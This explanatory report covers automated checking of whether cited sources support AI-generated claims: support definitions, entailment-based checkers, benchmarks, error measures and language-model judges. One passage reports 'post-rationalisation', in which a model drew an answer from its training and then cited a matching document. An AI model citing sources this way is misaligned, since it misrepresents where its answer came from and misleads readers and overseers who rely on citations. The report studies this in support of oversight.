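# Automated checking of whether cited evidence supports a generated claim

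## What it means for a source to support a claim

AI systems that search the web or a document collection often cite sources for the sentences they write. A citation lets a reader check a sentence, provided that the source supports it. Citation checking is the task of deciding whether the source does support the sentence. People can do this by reading the source, and a growing number of programs do it automatically. It is still unclear how far a program's verdict can replace a person's reading, which matters most where people rely on such verdicts to oversee AI systems.

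In this report, the *claim* is the sentence being checked, and the *passage* is the part of the source provided for judging it. A *checker* is any program that takes a claim and a passage and returns a verdict or a score. An *assessor* is a person who does the same job.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "George Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968," and cites this passage: "The English musician George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. His solo debut, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968." The pair adapts an example from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The checker has to decide whether a reader who accepts the passage, read in context, would accept that it says what the claim says. Here the answer is yes. With the same passage and other claims, it changes:

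| Claim | Relation to the passage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968. | Full support | The passage contains all of it. |
| Harrison released his first solo album in November 1968 and recorded part of it in Bombay. | Partial support | The date is there, the recording is not. |
| Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay. | No support | The passage has nothing about recording. |
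| *Wonderwall Music* came out in July 2006. | Contradiction | The passage gives a different date. |

The second claim has two *subclaims*, parts that a reader could check separately, and only one has support. The third claim is true, since Harrison did record in Bombay, but the citation is still bad.

Overseers want to automate this work because there is so much of it. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, tested research agents, which are AI systems that search over many steps and write up what they find. Reports from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations each, not counting unsupported ones. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found a median of 74 to 78 in-text citations in reports from a scholarly assistant. Checking citations by hand is slow. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the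 Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators judge 1,952 Japanese claims against up to ten web pages each. The 5,856 judgments took 294 hours, or about three minutes apiece. At that pace, one person would need five and a half hours to check 111 citations. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 academic peer reviewers, of whom 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations and 63.1% named the difficulty of finding the exact statement in the source. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that verification has replaced writing speed as the limit on research agents, and proposes to measure "audit effort", meaning whether a person can verify a result faster than they could redo the work.

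### Attributable to Identified Sources

Rashkin and colleagues gave support a formal definition called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim is attributable to a passage if a "generic hearer" would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the statement formed by putting "according to the passage" in front of the claim. The generic hearer is an idealisation. Real labels come from raters who differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply this test, and the definition does not fix the level of confidence.

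Context enters because many sentences mean nothing definite alone. If a user asks how old Harrison was when the album came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", no passage can support those five words until someone works out who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. AIS therefore applies the test to the sentence's *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but stands on its own: "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Time is also part of the context. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true or false only relative to a date. In full, a sentence in its context is AIS if four conditions hold:

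1. The system supplies one or more parts of some body of sources along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone statement, which rules out questions.
4. The explicature passes the "according to" test against the supplied parts.

The annotation procedure has two stages. Raters first read the system's output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they can understand all of the information in the output. The source is hidden at this stage because readers tend to use it to work out what a vague pronoun or garbled phrase means, and would then rate an unclear sentence as clear. Raters see the source only if they find the output interpretable, and then judge whether the source fully supports everything in the output.

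The standard at this second stage is all or nothing. If the source supports only some of the information, the rater marks the output "not fully attributable". Misleading wording, a slightly altered detail or the loss of important context leads to the same mark. Under the guidelines, raters use a test borrowed from journalism, in which they imagine that they wrote the source and ask whether they would accept the output as an accurate account of it. Trained raters reached moderate to high agreement under these rules. A drawback of this simple standard is that a sentence with one unsupported date receives the same label as one that says the opposite of its source.

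The procedure also yields two scores, the share of outputs that are interpretable and the share of interpretable outputs that are attributable. A system that writes many muddled sentences scores low on the first but may still score well on the second, so the attribution score means little without the interpretability score.

### Natural language inference

Most automatic checking grew out of natural language inference, an older task in language processing. A model is given two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and assigns one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means the premise leaves it open. In citation checking, the passage is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and entailment counts as support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues,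 2024) describes this as the usual way to evaluate citations. A checker trained on natural language inference is called an *entailment model*, and AutoAIS uses such a model to estimate the AIS label.

The three labels fit the Harrison table imperfectly. The first claim is an entailment and the fourth is a contradiction, but the second and third are both neutral. Partial support has no label of its own and counts as neutral, because a passage that establishes only half of a sentence does not entail the sentence.

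Strict entailment and AIS also differ on claims that need outside knowledge. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and the claim is that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source does not state that these three films make up the trilogy. Its figure for the first film is also for the theatrical edition, so the claim needs the assumption that it too refers to theatrical versions. A rater who knows the films will probably accept the claim, even though the source does not strictly entail it. Harrison's age is an easier case of the same kind, since it takes a subtraction and the assumption that "his" refers to Harrison. The people who label inference data also use common sense, so in practice the two standards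 differ only in degree.

Support and entailment can also differ when the source doesn't mention something. Niwa and colleagues used three main labels much like those of natural language inference (Supported, Refuted, NotEnoughInfo) but made an exception for claims that something has *not* happened. If the claim was that Japan's weather agency had not announced an early start to extreme heat, and none of the collected pages mentioned such an announcement, annotators marked the claim Supported. This is a sensible working rule for fact-checking, although the lack of any mention does not entail that there was no announcement.

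AIS can also be the stricter of the two. If a passage reports that a drug worked in a first small trial and failed in three larger ones, it logically entails the claim "The drug worked in its first trial." A rater who follows the instruction about missing context could still reject that claim.

### What support leaves out

Whether a passage supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. If an encyclopedia misprinted the album's date as 1986, a claim that repeated 1986 would be fully supported but false. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation in this way. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out the reverse case, in which an answer is correct but its citations fail to support it. A claim's truth can also change while the page stays the same. Niwa and colleagues tied every label to a reference date, and 46% of the questions behind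 their claims had answers that could change over time.

Whether a source is reliable is separate from whether it supports a claim, and Rashkin and colleagues explicitly left reliability to other measures. Some later evaluations check it separately. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, assesses the trustworthiness of the web domain independently of whether the page supports the claim. Reviewers in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) confirm that the link leads to the named source, that the source supports the specific claim and not a related one, and that the source is on an authorised list. Scores on such checks can differ widely. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that leading models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevant pages, but only 39 to 77% on factual support. According to the survey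 *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark audits the full chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

A claim can quote its source exactly and still lack support. Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who were treated with narcotics and had no history of addiction. More than 1,700 later works cite it, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital settings. Even a word-for-word quotation from the letter would not support the broader claim. A paraphrase can have full support even if it shares hardly any words with its source.

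The last distinction concerns how the system arrived at its sentence. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin", citing a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have drawn the answer from its training and then searched for a document that matched, which they call *post-rationalisation*. The text and the citation are identical in both cases. They call a citation *faithful* only if its document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

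To look for post-rationalisation, researchers took short statements, two to four tokens long on average, from the answers of Command R+, a 2024 model built for citing documents. They appended each statement to a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited. This shows that a matching phrase can attract a citation, at least in one model that is now old. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, and the researchers caution that inserting a document may change how the model works. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that input and output alone cannot reveal faithfulness, and examines the model's internal components instead. Neither an assessor nor a checker that reads only the claim and the passage has access to this kind of evidence.

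### Measuring a checker's errors

Studies compare checkers' verdicts with those of assessors. Suppose an assessor reads 100 citations and finds that 90 support their claims and 10 do not. A checker passes 85 of the 90 good citations and 4 of the 10 bad ones, and flags the rest. A *false acceptance* is a bad citation that the checker passes, and a *false rejection* is a good one that it flags. The last column below is for a useless checker that passes everything.

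| Measure | Definition | Example checker | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Share of bad citations that it passes | 4 of 10 = 40% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | Share of good citations that it flags | 5 of 90 = 5.6% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that fall on bad citations | 6 of 11 = 55% | undefined |
| Recall | Share of bad citations that it flags | 6 of 10 = 60% | 0% |
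| F1, bad citations | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.57 | 0 |
| F1, good citations | The same formula, counting passes instead of flags | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the two F1 scores | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Raw agreement | Share of verdicts that match the assessor's | 91% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | 0.52 | 0 |

Precision and recall depend on which class is the target. If the target is good citations, the same checker has 96% precision and 94% recall, which sounds excellent.

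Kappa adjusts the agreement rate for chance. The assessor calls 90% of the citations good and the checker passes 89%. If the two gave their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "good" 80.1% of the time (0.90 × 0.89) and both "bad" 1.1% of the time (0.10 × 0.11), so they would agree 81.2% of the time. They actually agree 91% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance, which gives (0.91 − 0.812) ÷ (1 − 0.812), or 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For comparison, two people who judged claim support on 100 claims for *DEER* reached 0.80.

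Raw agreement can be misleading when most citations are good. In the example, nine citations in ten are good, so any checker that passes most of them will look accurate, and the example checker's score differs by only one point from that of a checker that passes everything. Real batches can be similar. In the tests by Du and colleagues, 13 of the 16 systems had citation accuracy between 78 and 94%. These rates are estimates, because a language model judged the citations, but a program that passed every citation from the best-scoring system would have agreed with that model on about 94% of them.

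The mix of good and bad citations also changes how much a pass can be trusted. Suppose the example checker has the same two error rates, but half the citations are bad, which the results of Onweller and colleagues suggest is realistic. Raw agreement falls from 91% to about 77%, while kappa barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.54. But the share of passed citations that are bad rises from about 4% to 30%.

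Many checkers return a score and pass a citation if its score is above a chosen threshold, called the checker's *operating point*. A stricter threshold passes fewer bad citations but flags more good ones. An overseer who reads only what the checker flags spends a few minutes on each false rejection but doesn't see the false acceptances.

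## Entailment models and summarisation metrics as citation checkers

An entailment model can be used to check a citation in three steps. A program enters the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The model computes a raw score for each of its three labels and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then compares the probability of entailment with a threshold. Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. This citation passes with a threshold of 0.5 but fails with 0.8. The comparison ignores the other two probabilities, so a source that contradicts the claim and a source that doesn't mention it can get the same verdict.

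The score of 0.786 depends on the examples the model was trained on, and is not a measured probability that a reader would agree. A threshold that works for news articles may work badly for scientific papers.

### AutoAIS

AutoAIS began as a way to score edits. In *RARR* (2022), Luyu Gao and colleagues had a language model search the web for evidence about text it had already written, then revise the text to agree with that evidence. To check whether the revision helped, they ran an entailment model on each sentence paired with each piece of evidence, kept each sentence's highest score, and averaged these over the text.

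Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, applied AutoAIS to short answers, each with one Wikipedia paragraph as its source. A bare answer such as "230 million years ago" can't serve as a hypothesis because it isn't a full claim, so the checker received the question as well. In effect, it tested whether the paragraph entailed that the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago. The checker was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, further trained on six datasets of inference, fact-checking and paraphrase examples. T5 outputs its label as text, so the researchers took the probability the model gave the positive label and counted the citation as good if it was 0.5 or above. A system's AutoAIS score is the share of its answers that pass. AutoAIS tracked human AIS labels closely for whole systems but much less well for single answers.

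The T5 checker goes back to *TRUE* (2022), in which Honovich and colleagues compared automatic metrics for detecting text that is inconsistent with its source. They put 11 labelled datasets into one yes-or-no format, covering summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking. The metrics included simple word overlap, entailment models, and methods that generate questions from a text and look for the same answers in its source. *TRUE* tested whether a metric could separate consistent from inconsistent individual texts, which is closer to a citation checker's task than ranking whole systems, the test used in much earlier work. Large entailment models and the question-based methods did best, and an entailment model is simpler to run because it doesn't generate questions.

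### From summaries to cited sources

Summarisation researchers faced a very similar problem when AI systems still rarely cited sources. A summary should contain only information from its article, so a metric for errors in summaries has to compare generated sentences with a source text. People had also labelled thousands of machine-written summaries for such errors, which developers could use to test checkers.

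One obstacle was length. Entailment models had mostly trained on single-sentence premises and did poorly when the premise was a whole article. Laban and colleagues (2022), in *SummaC*, got around this by cutting both texts into sentences and scoring every pair. Here is a small matrix for three generated sentences about George Harrison, with invented scores:

| Source sentence | "Harrison's first solo album came out in November 1968." | "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." | "*Wonderwall Music* was the first album on Apple Records." |
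|---|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Harrison's solo debut, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Apple Records released *Wonderwall Music* as its first album. | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| **Highest score** | **0.94** | **0.21** | **0.92** |

SummaC takes the highest score in each column, assuming that one good source sentence is enough, and averages the results, which gives (0.94 + 0.21 + 0.92) ÷ 3 = 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the whole text passes. That may be acceptable for grading a summary, but the average hides the low middle score, so a citation checker should judge each column by its own maximum. The 0.21 is also wrong, because the source does support Harrison's age, but the birth date and the release date are in different rows and no single pair contains both. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces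 the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the distribution of all the scores in a column. It is less sensitive to one stray high score, but it still relies on scores for single pairs.

AlignScore (Zha and colleagues, 2023) splits the source into larger chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words). It scores each generated sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores. All three Harrison sentences would fit in one chunk, so the model could at least receive both dates together. Zha and colleagues trained a single model to give a general "alignment" score for whether one text contains all the information in another without contradicting it. The 4.7 million training examples came from seven tasks, including inference, question answering, paraphrase and fact-checking.

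A summary has a single known source, whereas an answer may cite a different web page for every sentence. Much of a page may be menus, adverts or comments, so someone has to decide which text to give the checker. When a sentence cites several pages, a program can join them into one premise or score each page separately and keep the best result. The choice matters if Harrison's birth date is on one page and the album's date is on another, because only the two pages together support the claim about his age.

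### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) joined the cited passages in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Systems answer from a collection of 100-word passages and may cite up to three per sentence. The T5 checker from *TRUE* produces two scores.

A sentence has a *citation recall* of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise, its recall is 0.

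*Citation precision* applies to a single citation. It is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it on its own does not entail the sentence *and* the remaining citations still entail the sentence.

Suppose a system writes "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out" and cites three passages. Passage A gives his birth date, B gives the release date and C describes recording sessions in Bombay. Suppose too that the checker can do the subtraction. The three together entail the sentence, so recall is 1. Precision works out as follows:

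| Citation | Entails the sentence alone? | Do the others entail it? | Irrelevant? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (birth date) | No | No | No | 1 |
| B (release date) | No | No | No | 1 |
| C (Bombay sessions) | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Average precision is 2/3. If A had been missing, recall and the precision of both B and C would have been 0, even though B would still contain half of the evidence needed to support the sentence.

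The rule deliberately allows some redundancy, because people often cite extra sources to be more convincing. Two passages that each support the whole sentence both score 1. The rule is harsher on passages that give only partial support. If C were instead a second page that gives Harrison's birth date, either A or C could be removed, because the other would still supply the date. Both would therefore count as irrelevant and precision would fall to 1/3, although a reader would object to one of them at most. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their checker cannot detect partial support and that this lowers precision compared with human ratings. Such rules can affect scores substantially. When *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) rescored models with revised metrics, precision for one GPT-3.5-turbo setup rose from 39.5% to 72.3%, while recall rose only from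 23.7% to 26.1%.

High scores on both measures don't mean an answer is useful. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, since a text entails itself. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness.

### MiniCheck and LLM-AggreFact

By 2024, researchers could ask a large language model whether a document supported a claim, but this was expensive. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 model calls. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) set out to train a small checker to do the same work. They argued that existing small checkers tended to miss individual facts in a claim and had trouble combining information from several sentences. Ordinary inference datasets contain few examples that test these abilities, and real errors are slow to label,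 so they used GPT-4 to generate suitable training examples.

One of their two methods starts from a claim. A language model splits the claim into facts and, for each fact, writes two sentences that imply it only when combined. For Harrison's age, the two sentences would give his birth date and the album's release date. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all of these sentences, which serves as an example of a document that supports the claim. It also writes a version that omits one sentence, which is kept only if a further check finds that the fact no longer follows.

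The shortened document still supports any claim that leaves out the affected fact. The method therefore pairs each document with many combinations of facts, which produces near-identical examples with opposite labels. A model can't tell these apart by topic or wording, so it has to check every fact.

The other method starts from a human-written document, which is closer to the text the checker will process in use. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The program then removes source sentences one at a time and tests which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. It also tests each summary sentence against the other two thirds.

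Both of MiniCheck's methods for generating synthetic training data create unsupported examples by leaving out evidence, without changing names or numbers in the claim. Tang and colleagues combined 14,000 of these synthetic examples with 21,000 from ANLI, an older inference dataset, and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" labels in ANLI as unsupported. Their best model has 770 million parameters, about a fourteenth of the AutoAIS checker's size, and they reported that it was about as accurate as GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. If a claim has several sources, MiniCheck scores each one separately and takes the highest score. This assumes that a single document can support any valid claim, which Tang and colleagues found adequate for the datasets they studied.

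Those datasets make up LLM-AggreFact, which they released along with the model and which has become the standard test for small checkers. It brings together claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The original version had ten datasets, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added RAGTruth. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the counts for the current test set:

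| Dataset | Where the claims come from | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| LFQA | Long answers based on retrieved documents | 1,911 | 41% |
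| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts | 3,702 | 20% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Model answers, with evidence found afterwards | 1,566 | 76% |
| RAGTruth | Text generated from supplied documents | 16,371 | 8% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences written by people | 358 | 69% |

Only some of the leaderboard's 11 datasets test citation checking in the strict sense. Four consist of summaries, and in REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT the evidence was not part of the original answer. The leaderboard scores each dataset by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. A checker that passes everything therefore gets 50% on each dataset, whereas it would score well on raw agreement if most citations were good. The overall score is the unweighted average across datasets,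 so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, which has more than half of all the claims.

### Passage length, claim splitting and context

The same checker can give different verdicts on the same citation depending on how a program prepares the two texts.

Three of ALCE's 100-word passages fit within the 512 tokens that T5 models normally handle, but a full web page usually doesn't. If the checker cuts the page to fit, a claim that rests on the last paragraph will look unsupported. Scoring the page in chunks and keeping the highest score avoids this but gives a bad citation more chances to pass. If a checker wrongly passed 2% of chunks and its errors were independent, it would accept an unsupported citation to a 20-chunk page 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Chunks from one page are not really independent, so this only indicates the direction of the error. Chunking can also separate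 a finding from its limits, for instance by putting the result in one chunk and the fact that it covers only hospital patients in another.

Later small models accept much longer texts. The model card for Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a successor to MiniCheck, recommends splitting texts into chunks only when they exceed 32,000 tokens, but notes that a different chunk size may work better in some uses.

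Many systems split a claim into subclaims and check each one. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model summarising a television discussion writes that some airlines consider both weather and labour problems to be outside their control, and that experts disagree. This sentence contains four subclaims. The one that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported, because the expert in the source disagreed about labour but accepted that airlines can't control the weather. A checker that scores the sentence as a whole can easily miss this error.

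Splitting can also lose information. An OpenAI guide to building a fact-checker splits a sentence about a fall in unemployment and a company merger "the same week" into one claim about each event, which removes the timing. Evidence could fully support both claims even if the events were months apart.

Splitting a claim into subclaims also increases false rejections, because the claim normally passes only if every subclaim passes. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of supported subclaims, independently of one another, it would reject about 19% of supported claims with four subclaims.

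Hobbs and Hinson have some evidence of both effects from GauntletScore, a commercial system that checks claims in parts and combines the verdicts of three models. On AggreFact-CNN, where a "claim" is a summary of several sentences, it was right about 15 summaries that one of its component models got wrong alone. It got eight of these right because it read the summary one sentence at a time. On WiCE, it passed only 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for the same component model. A sample of its WiCE errors included rejections of fair paraphrases and of claims with a trivial detail missing. This evidence is suggestive at best, since AI agents sorted the errors without human checking and GauntletScore differs from its components in more than splitting. MiniCheck did well without a splitting step in its developers' tests, probably because it was trained on data that already required checking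 each fact.

*Making a claim self-contained.* AIS evaluates a sentence by its explicature, a paraphrase that can be understood without context, but most checkers need this paraphrase as input. In *decontextualisation*, a technique from Choi and colleagues (2021), a model writes it before the check. Bohnet and colleagues got a similar result more simply by supplying the question. Rewriting can also change the claim. If the model wrongly takes the "he" in "He was 25 years old" to be Paul McCartney, the checker will assess a claim that the system never made.

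The source sometimes needs the same treatment. The SummaC matrix above repeats Harrison's name in the second row, but a real article would more likely have "His solo debut". A program that scores that sentence alone has nothing to connect the album to Harrison.

### Small checkers in 2025 and 2026

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked first when the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard opened. It kept MiniCheck's basic design but used a larger model and synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B.

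One approach is to have the checker explain its verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model on examples that put a few lines of reasoning before a "YES" or "NO". *FaithLens* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for a correct verdict and a good explanation. *InFi-Check* (2026) focuses instead on the training data, with 15,660 synthetic examples that link each sentence of a claim to the source sentences behind it. These designs give a human reviewer something to check besides a score, but they have to generate more text for every claim.

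The other approach is to generate no text. TypeSafe, an AI company, released Jev in September 2026 as a *decision model*. A developer supplies a question and the permitted answers, such as "supported" and "not supported", and the model returns a probability for each. About twenty alternatives appeared within a month, according to Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026). For citation checking, a decision model is close to the old entailment model, which also assigns probabilities to a short list of labels, but the developer chooses the labels with each request, and the underlying model is much larger and more general.

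Decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson recorded it. The table adds the best model under ten billion parameters from their list:

| Checker | Developer | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% |
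| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | Not listed | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not listed | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8% |

These models are small only compared with the largest language models, since even the last one has more than ten times as many parameters as MiniCheck. But size doesn't seem to fully explain performance. *HalluGuard* (2025), which presents another small reasoning checker, lists the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B at 77.6%, about level with the 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4.

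The decision models differ more in how people can use and adapt them than in their scores. Jev's weights are closed, while Clef and Perplexity's model have open licences. Cloudflare launched Clef with a service for fine-tuning decision models on a developer's own data (*Introducing Clef*, 2026). An earlier Nimble model from Bespoke Labs is a set of small add-on weights for Qwen3.5-9B, licensed only for non-commercial use (*Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*).

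These checkers are attractive mainly because they are cheap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking a thousand claims at about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. The two had similar balanced accuracy, but Jev accepted more unsupported claims.

GauntletScore first checks each claim with two decision models, then with a larger general model unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. It needed the larger model for about 80% of claims, so it loses much of the saving from using smaller models. It scored 79.51% on LLM-AggreFact, against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, describe the two systems as statistically indistinguishable. AggreFact-CNN, one of the benchmark's datasets, has only 57 unsupported claims, and a different verdict on one of them would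 change a checker's overall average by 0.08 points, more than the gap between the two systems.

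## Language models prompted or trained to judge support

A *language-model judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts or trains further to decide whether the cited evidence supports a claim. Unlike an entailment model, a judge takes written instructions, so a developer can change the standard of support by rewriting a few sentences.

A typical prompt contains an instruction, a list of permitted labels, the claim, the passage and a required output format, such as a form with named fields. Many prompts also ask the model to give some reasoning, or quote the supporting words from the passage, before its verdict. The order matters because a language model generates text in sequence, so its reasoning can affect the verdict only if the reasoning comes first.

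Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, published a full prompt of this kind. They tested chatbots that answer questions about heart disease and diabetes and back each claim with word-for-word quotes from clinical guidelines. The judge receives the user's question, one claim and its quotes. In paraphrase, its instructions are:

1. Treat the quote as the only evidence. Use the question to work out whom the claim is about, and ignore outside knowledge.
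2. Write brief reasoning, then copy out the words of the quote that support the claim, or state that there are none.
3. Choose between fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. One contradicted point makes the whole claim contradicted. In a true toss-up, choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit.
4. If the claim falls short, decide whether the quote makes the point at all. If it doesn't, the claim contains an unsupported addition. If it does but the claim goes further, the claim is an overstatement.

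In one case, a chatbot wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. The cited quote mentioned the aspirin but not when to start it, so it only partly supported the claim.

Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with the judge (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85). Wherever they disagreed with the judge, it gave the claim less credit than they did, perhaps partly because of the toss-up rule.

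### How wording moves the threshold

When a judge returns a label instead of a score, the wording of its prompt affects how strict it is, much as a numerical threshold would. Suppose a guideline says doctors "may consider" a drug, and a chatbot writes that they should prescribe it. A judge prompted only to check whether the facts, numbers and dates match could pass this claim, because the drug and the patients are the same. Zhang and colleagues' prompt has a separate criterion for overstatement, so the claim would be rated only partially supported. Their main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found overstatement in 420 of 7,049 claims. It rated 55% of the claims fully supported, and without this criterion the figure could have been as high as 61%.

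Changing the model had a larger effect. With the same prompt and claims, GPT-5-mini rated 53% fully supported and Grok 4.3 only 43%.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured the effect of stricter wording on legal citations. Lawyers often cite a particular page of a court opinion. Verma took real citations and changed only the page number, so that the judge saw a page from the right case that usually didn't support the claim. The baseline prompt asked whether the citation was "on point". A stricter version told the model to check that any quoted words were on the page, and not to accept a page merely because its topic was right. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. These are some of the results for court opinions:

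| Judge | Bad citations caught: baseline → stricter | Good citations flagged: baseline → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

With the stricter prompt, all fourteen model configurations caught more bad citations but also flagged more good ones. Verma concludes that the prompt made the judges more sceptical but no better at telling good citations from bad. This describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well. It is less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the bad citations while its false rejection rate rose by one point.

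A prompt's wording can also loosen the standard for support. Under the prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), an answer that uses information from outside the context is unfaithful only if it contradicts the context or if the task requires an answer based on the context. For other tasks, the answer may draw on the model's own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it. This rule may suit a general chatbot, but a citation checker that used it would pass many claims that the source doesn't mention.

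### AttrScore

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to use language models for this task. Their framework, AttrScore, takes a question, an answer and one cited reference, and returns one of three labels:

- *Attributable*: the reference fully supports the answer.
- *Extrapolatory*: the reference doesn't contain enough information to support the answer.
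- *Contradictory*: the answer contradicts the reference.

The labels correspond to entailment, neutral and contradiction, so partial support counts as extrapolatory. Yue and colleagues classified errors by type rather than by degree of support because developers might need different fixes for a wrong figure and a missing one. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) later used four labels, which separate an insufficient source from an irrelevant one.

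AttrScore can work by prompting an existing model with definitions of the labels, with or without a few worked examples, or by fine-tuning a smaller model. Few labelled citations existed in 2023, so the researchers adapted data from related tasks, taking 20,000 examples each from question answering, fact-checking and inference, and 3,800 from summarisation. Fact-checking and inference datasets already had three suitable labels, and the summarisation datasets marked errors that could be relabelled.

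The question-answering data needed more work. In one example, the question was which apostle had a thorn in his side, the answer was Paul, and the reference was a Wikipedia passage about the phrase "thorn in the flesh". The original example was attributable. Changing Paul to Phillip in the answer, or to John in the passage, made it contradictory. Replacing the passage with one about the Old English letter thorn made it extrapolatory.

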